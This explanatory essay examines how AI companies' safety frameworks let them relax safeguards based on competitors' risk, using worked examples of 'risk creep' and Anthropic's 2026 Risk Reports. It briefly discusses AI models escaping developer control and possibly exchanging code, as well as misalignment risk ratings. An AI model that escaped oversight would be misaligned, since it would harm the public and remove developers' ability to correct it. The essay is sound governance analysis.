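By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found that at least six of them referred to competitor-relative risk, openly or by implication. The wording of four differed a good deal:

| Company and version | When the comparison matters | How it works |
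|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
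| Meta, February 2025 | A threat could be carried out without Meta's model | The model doesn't reach Meta's "critical" threshold |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that changing its own safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

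In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the view that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry applies them.

Meta put the comparison into its definition of a critical model, which a model meets only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival both release models that could guide a terrorist through the same attack. The attack could happen with either model alone, so neither is critical by this test, as in the problem of the two gunmen. Meta wouldn't need a clause about lowering its safeguards, because the requirement for the strictest ones would never apply. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta uses the definition in practice.

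The other two companies, Microsoft and Amazon, measure how much help a model gives beyond existing tools. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models among those tools.

In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. It added the broader clause in October 2024. Version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has no clause for lowering a required safeguard because of rivals' behaviour. Anthropic has less need of one now that it no longer promises to pause. The company now lists safeguards it expects to maintain whatever others do, such as filters against biological weapons that are at least as robust as its first ones. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them if its rivals don't.

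### Three judgements about a rival

A company using a clause like OpenAI's has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how loosening its own safeguards would change the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks don't explain how companies would make these judgements.

Labs find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic adopted its stricter protections of May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published test scores, which can exaggerate performance or come from different testing methods. A company that overestimates the danger of a rival's model will loosen its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but such tests are uncommon.

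Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers don't reveal them all. Two companies may also get equally good results by different methods. Even the company that runs the safeguards can be wrong about them, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows. For about eleven months, traffic from contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models bypassed the filters because it carried an "internal use" label. Mowshowitz estimates that roughly 50,000 people were involved. A competitor could hardly have detected a problem that Anthropic missed in its own systems.

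Williams and colleagues also expect bias, since companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Commercial pressure adds to this bias because strict safeguards cost money and take time, although they can also win customers and staff who value safety.

One lab's mistake about a rival's safeguards can spread to other labs. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has weak safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%, and it rises with the number of labs, as in the unilateralist's curse. If that lab then loosens its own safeguards, the other four will have a competitor whose safeguards really are weak.

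### Why the total doesn't stay the same

Even if a company judges its rival correctly, the total risk stays constant only under special conditions, and these differ by type of harm.

Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of delusions. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and its model causes one serious incident a year for every 100,000 of them, or 100 incidents. Another company has 90 million users and better safeguards, with one incident per million users, or 90. (All the figures are invented.)

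| The company's safeguards | Its incidents | Both companies' incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 190 |
| Loosened, but still twice as good as the rival's | 450 | 550 |
| Loosened to the rival's level | 900 | 1,000 |

The middle row would satisfy OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer, yet the total nearly triples. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk would have to rule this out, and applying it requires the hardest of the three judgements.

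The companies' argument is better for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already use a capable and willing model gains little from another one like it. But this assumes the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. Some people will simply use the best-known model. Downloading an open-weight model and finding hardware to run it also takes more effort than opening an app.

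It also assumes that two models are no more useful together than one. Suppose an attack has two steps. The rival's model succeeds at the first 60% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the company's model has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes the attack in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of attempts. An attacker who can use both completes it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The two models might get the same overall capability score, but removing the safeguards on the company's model would still make the attack six times as likely to succeed.

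Risks from loss of control can also add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, nearly double. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make things worse by exchanging code or amplifying each other's behaviour. If the models would fail only in the same circumstances, the second adds less risk. Either way, a developer has no reason to expect its own model to be harmless just because a rival's is dangerous.

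Comparison with competitors makes most sense for safeguards against theft of a model's weights. If anyone can legally download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one. This probably explains why Google DeepMind's clause concerns security. As Williams and colleagues read it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when they set security measures, but leaves unclear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

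### How ten small steps become a large one

Suppose every lab agrees that no new model may be more than 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. The riskiest model today has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The next lab releases a model with a 1.05% chance, the lab after that may go 5% higher again, and so on. If every lab uses its full allowance, the risk of the newest model after n steps is

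1% × 1.05ⁿ

| Steps | Limit set by the riskiest existing model | Limit set by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 1.05% |
| 15 | 2.08% | 1.05% |

If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, which is the most the limit allows, ten releases raise the risk by 63% and fifteen more than double it, although no lab has broken the limit. Five labs that each release two models a year would make ten releases in a year. The total risk rises by more than 63% if the older models stay in use.

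Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The baseline moves with each release, which makes dangerous releases look steadily more acceptable. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's consultation raised a different worry about annual baseline updates, that they would make good projects look steadily less useful.

A lab can use a fixed baseline so that competitors' releases don't make its next model look safer. Anthropic asks whether a model could stand in for the rare specialists that a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. It suggests using a world with only the AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so a rival's release in 2026 wouldn't change the comparison.

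OpenAI's rule would prevent the gradual rise if every lab followed it, because a lab that must stay more protective than the riskiest developer can't exceed that developer's risk. But standards could still fall suddenly. Suppose four labs each pose an independent risk of 1% and a fifth poses 3%, for a total of about 7%. If the first four all move to 2.9%, each is still safer than the fifth, but the total is about 14%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and each of the four might think its own increase too small to count.

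A lab can be the first to lower its standards without being reckless. Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. If it released one with light safeguards because the benefits seemed large, other labs could cite that model as a reason to loosen their own safeguards, even if their models didn't offer the same benefits.

### Trains, aircraft and asbestos

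European railways also compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). A new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so ten steps can't raise the risk, and if each new system is 5% safer than the last, ten steps cut it by 40%. The AI clauses use the least careful competitor as the baseline instead. The rail rule would still be a poor guide for AI if existing models were already too dangerous, because it doesn't require anyone to improve on them.

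Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find to the AI companies' reasoning is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if many already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict government oversight, so none of them decides alone whether the comparison is sound.

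Courts may not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without their mine. In some jurisdictions, a court would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that removed a safeguard it had installed would be in an even weaker position, because it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

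### What a fixed ceiling would change

A ceiling on absolute risk would stop the ten-step rise at once. If no model may pose a risk above 1%, a lab that wants to release one at 1.05% has to improve its safeguards or wait, whatever its competitors have done. But if its competitors ignore the ceiling, the lab is in the same position as one that pauses alone.

A ceiling for each model doesn't limit the total, though. Five models that each carry an independent risk of 1% pose a combined risk of 4.9%, and ten pose 9.6%. A government that wanted to keep the total for five labs below 2% could allow each about 0.4% if it divided the risk equally. It would also have to decide whether a large lab should get a larger allowance than a small one. Standard-setters face a similar attributional question when they derive companies' climate targets from a global carbon budget.

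Absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, and Williams and colleagues accept that comparisons are generally easier to make. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated the danger from novel biological weapons. For each hostile group or state, it gave a 1% to 10% chance of a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance that somebody then uses the weapon within a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group or state. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times as high and would be consistent with about ten such groups.

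The high estimate in that range is 400 times the low one. If the ceiling were 1 in 1,000 per decade, the low estimate would be a twentieth of it and the high estimate 20 times it. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low.

A regulator could instead specify the safeguards that a model with certain abilities must have. These would be easier to test than a probability, and a competitor's carelessness would not lower the requirement. Anthropic's commitment to keep its filters at least as robust as the first ones is a limited version of this, although the company set the rule itself and can change it.

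### How Anthropic reports both measures

Anthropic's current policy has rules about what the company must disclose and who must approve it, rather than a ceiling. The company must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already do.

Further rules apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

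The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If the comparison plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, must also approve the report. Williams and Freund say this approval is needed whenever a decision is "partly" based on the comparison, but the policy's wording is narrower. Anthropic doesn't define "major", and it could give the comparison some weight without a vote by the board and the trust.

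These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. They don't limit the risk, because the company could go ahead at any level if its board and the trust approved. In the ten-step example, outsiders could see the risk rising, but the rules wouldn't stop it.

### The risk if everyone behaved like Anthropic

Anthropic gave "absolute" risk an unusual meaning in its February 2026 Risk Report. It is the risk the whole industry would impose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". (The current policy also uses the word for the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards.)

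The three-lab example shows that the February definition gives neither an average share nor a marginal effect. The risk is 13% with careless labs A and B and careful lab C. With three careless labs it would be 14%, as in the earlier case where a careless newcomer took C's place. Suppose that with three labs like C it would be 6%.

| Measure | Lab A | Lab C |
|---|---|---|
| Average share, with labs of equal size | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
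| Leave-one-out difference | 2 points | 1 point |
| Risk if all three labs were like this one | 14% | 6% |

B's figures are the same as A's, so the three labs' figures in the last row sum to 34%, far more than the real 13%. They aren't supposed to sum to 13%, because each describes a different imaginary industry.

This measure is close to the Kantian test. A lab can't improve its figure by pointing to worse competitors, and can calculate it without knowing their secrets. The measure also rewards care, unlike a share based on size. It suits a lab that hopes others will copy its practices.

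But absolute risk can make a lab look safer than the industry it belongs to. C could truthfully report an absolute risk of 6% while the public faces a risk of 13%. The measure also leaves out C's effect on the other labs. If C's success makes A and B hurry, the resulting harm isn't counted, because it comes from their carelessness and the imaginary industry has no careless labs. Anthropic discusses acceleration separately in its Risk Reports, so a reader who looked only at the ratings would miss it.

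### The August 2026 ratings

Anthropic's August Risk Report covers its models up to 15 July. Mowshowitz welcomes the fact that it addresses both absolute and competitor-relative risk. The main ratings had become less reassuring since February:

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
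| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons, low with substantial uncertainty for new ones | Low but not negligible |

Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for changing the misalignment rating. The company also raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low after discovering the contractor traffic that had bypassed its filters.

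None of these ratings is "high", so the August report shouldn't have triggered the extra rules about competitors, which haven't yet had a real test. Anthropic decides for itself when the risk is high, which gives it a reason to avoid that rating. Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, and would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium.

Outside reviewers can check part of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That matters because Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to private data for this review, whereas *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"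 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer with METR's level of access at several labs could also compare their safeguards, which no lab can do reliably by itself.

The two measures can diverge quickly. At first, no released rival to Claude Mythos Preview had similar hacking ability, so its competitor-relative risk was almost as high as its full risk. The competitor-relative figure fell once GPT-5.5 came out, although neither Mythos Preview nor its safeguards had changed. A rule based on that figure would therefore have been strictest for the first lab to reach a dangerous ability and looser for each lab that followed.
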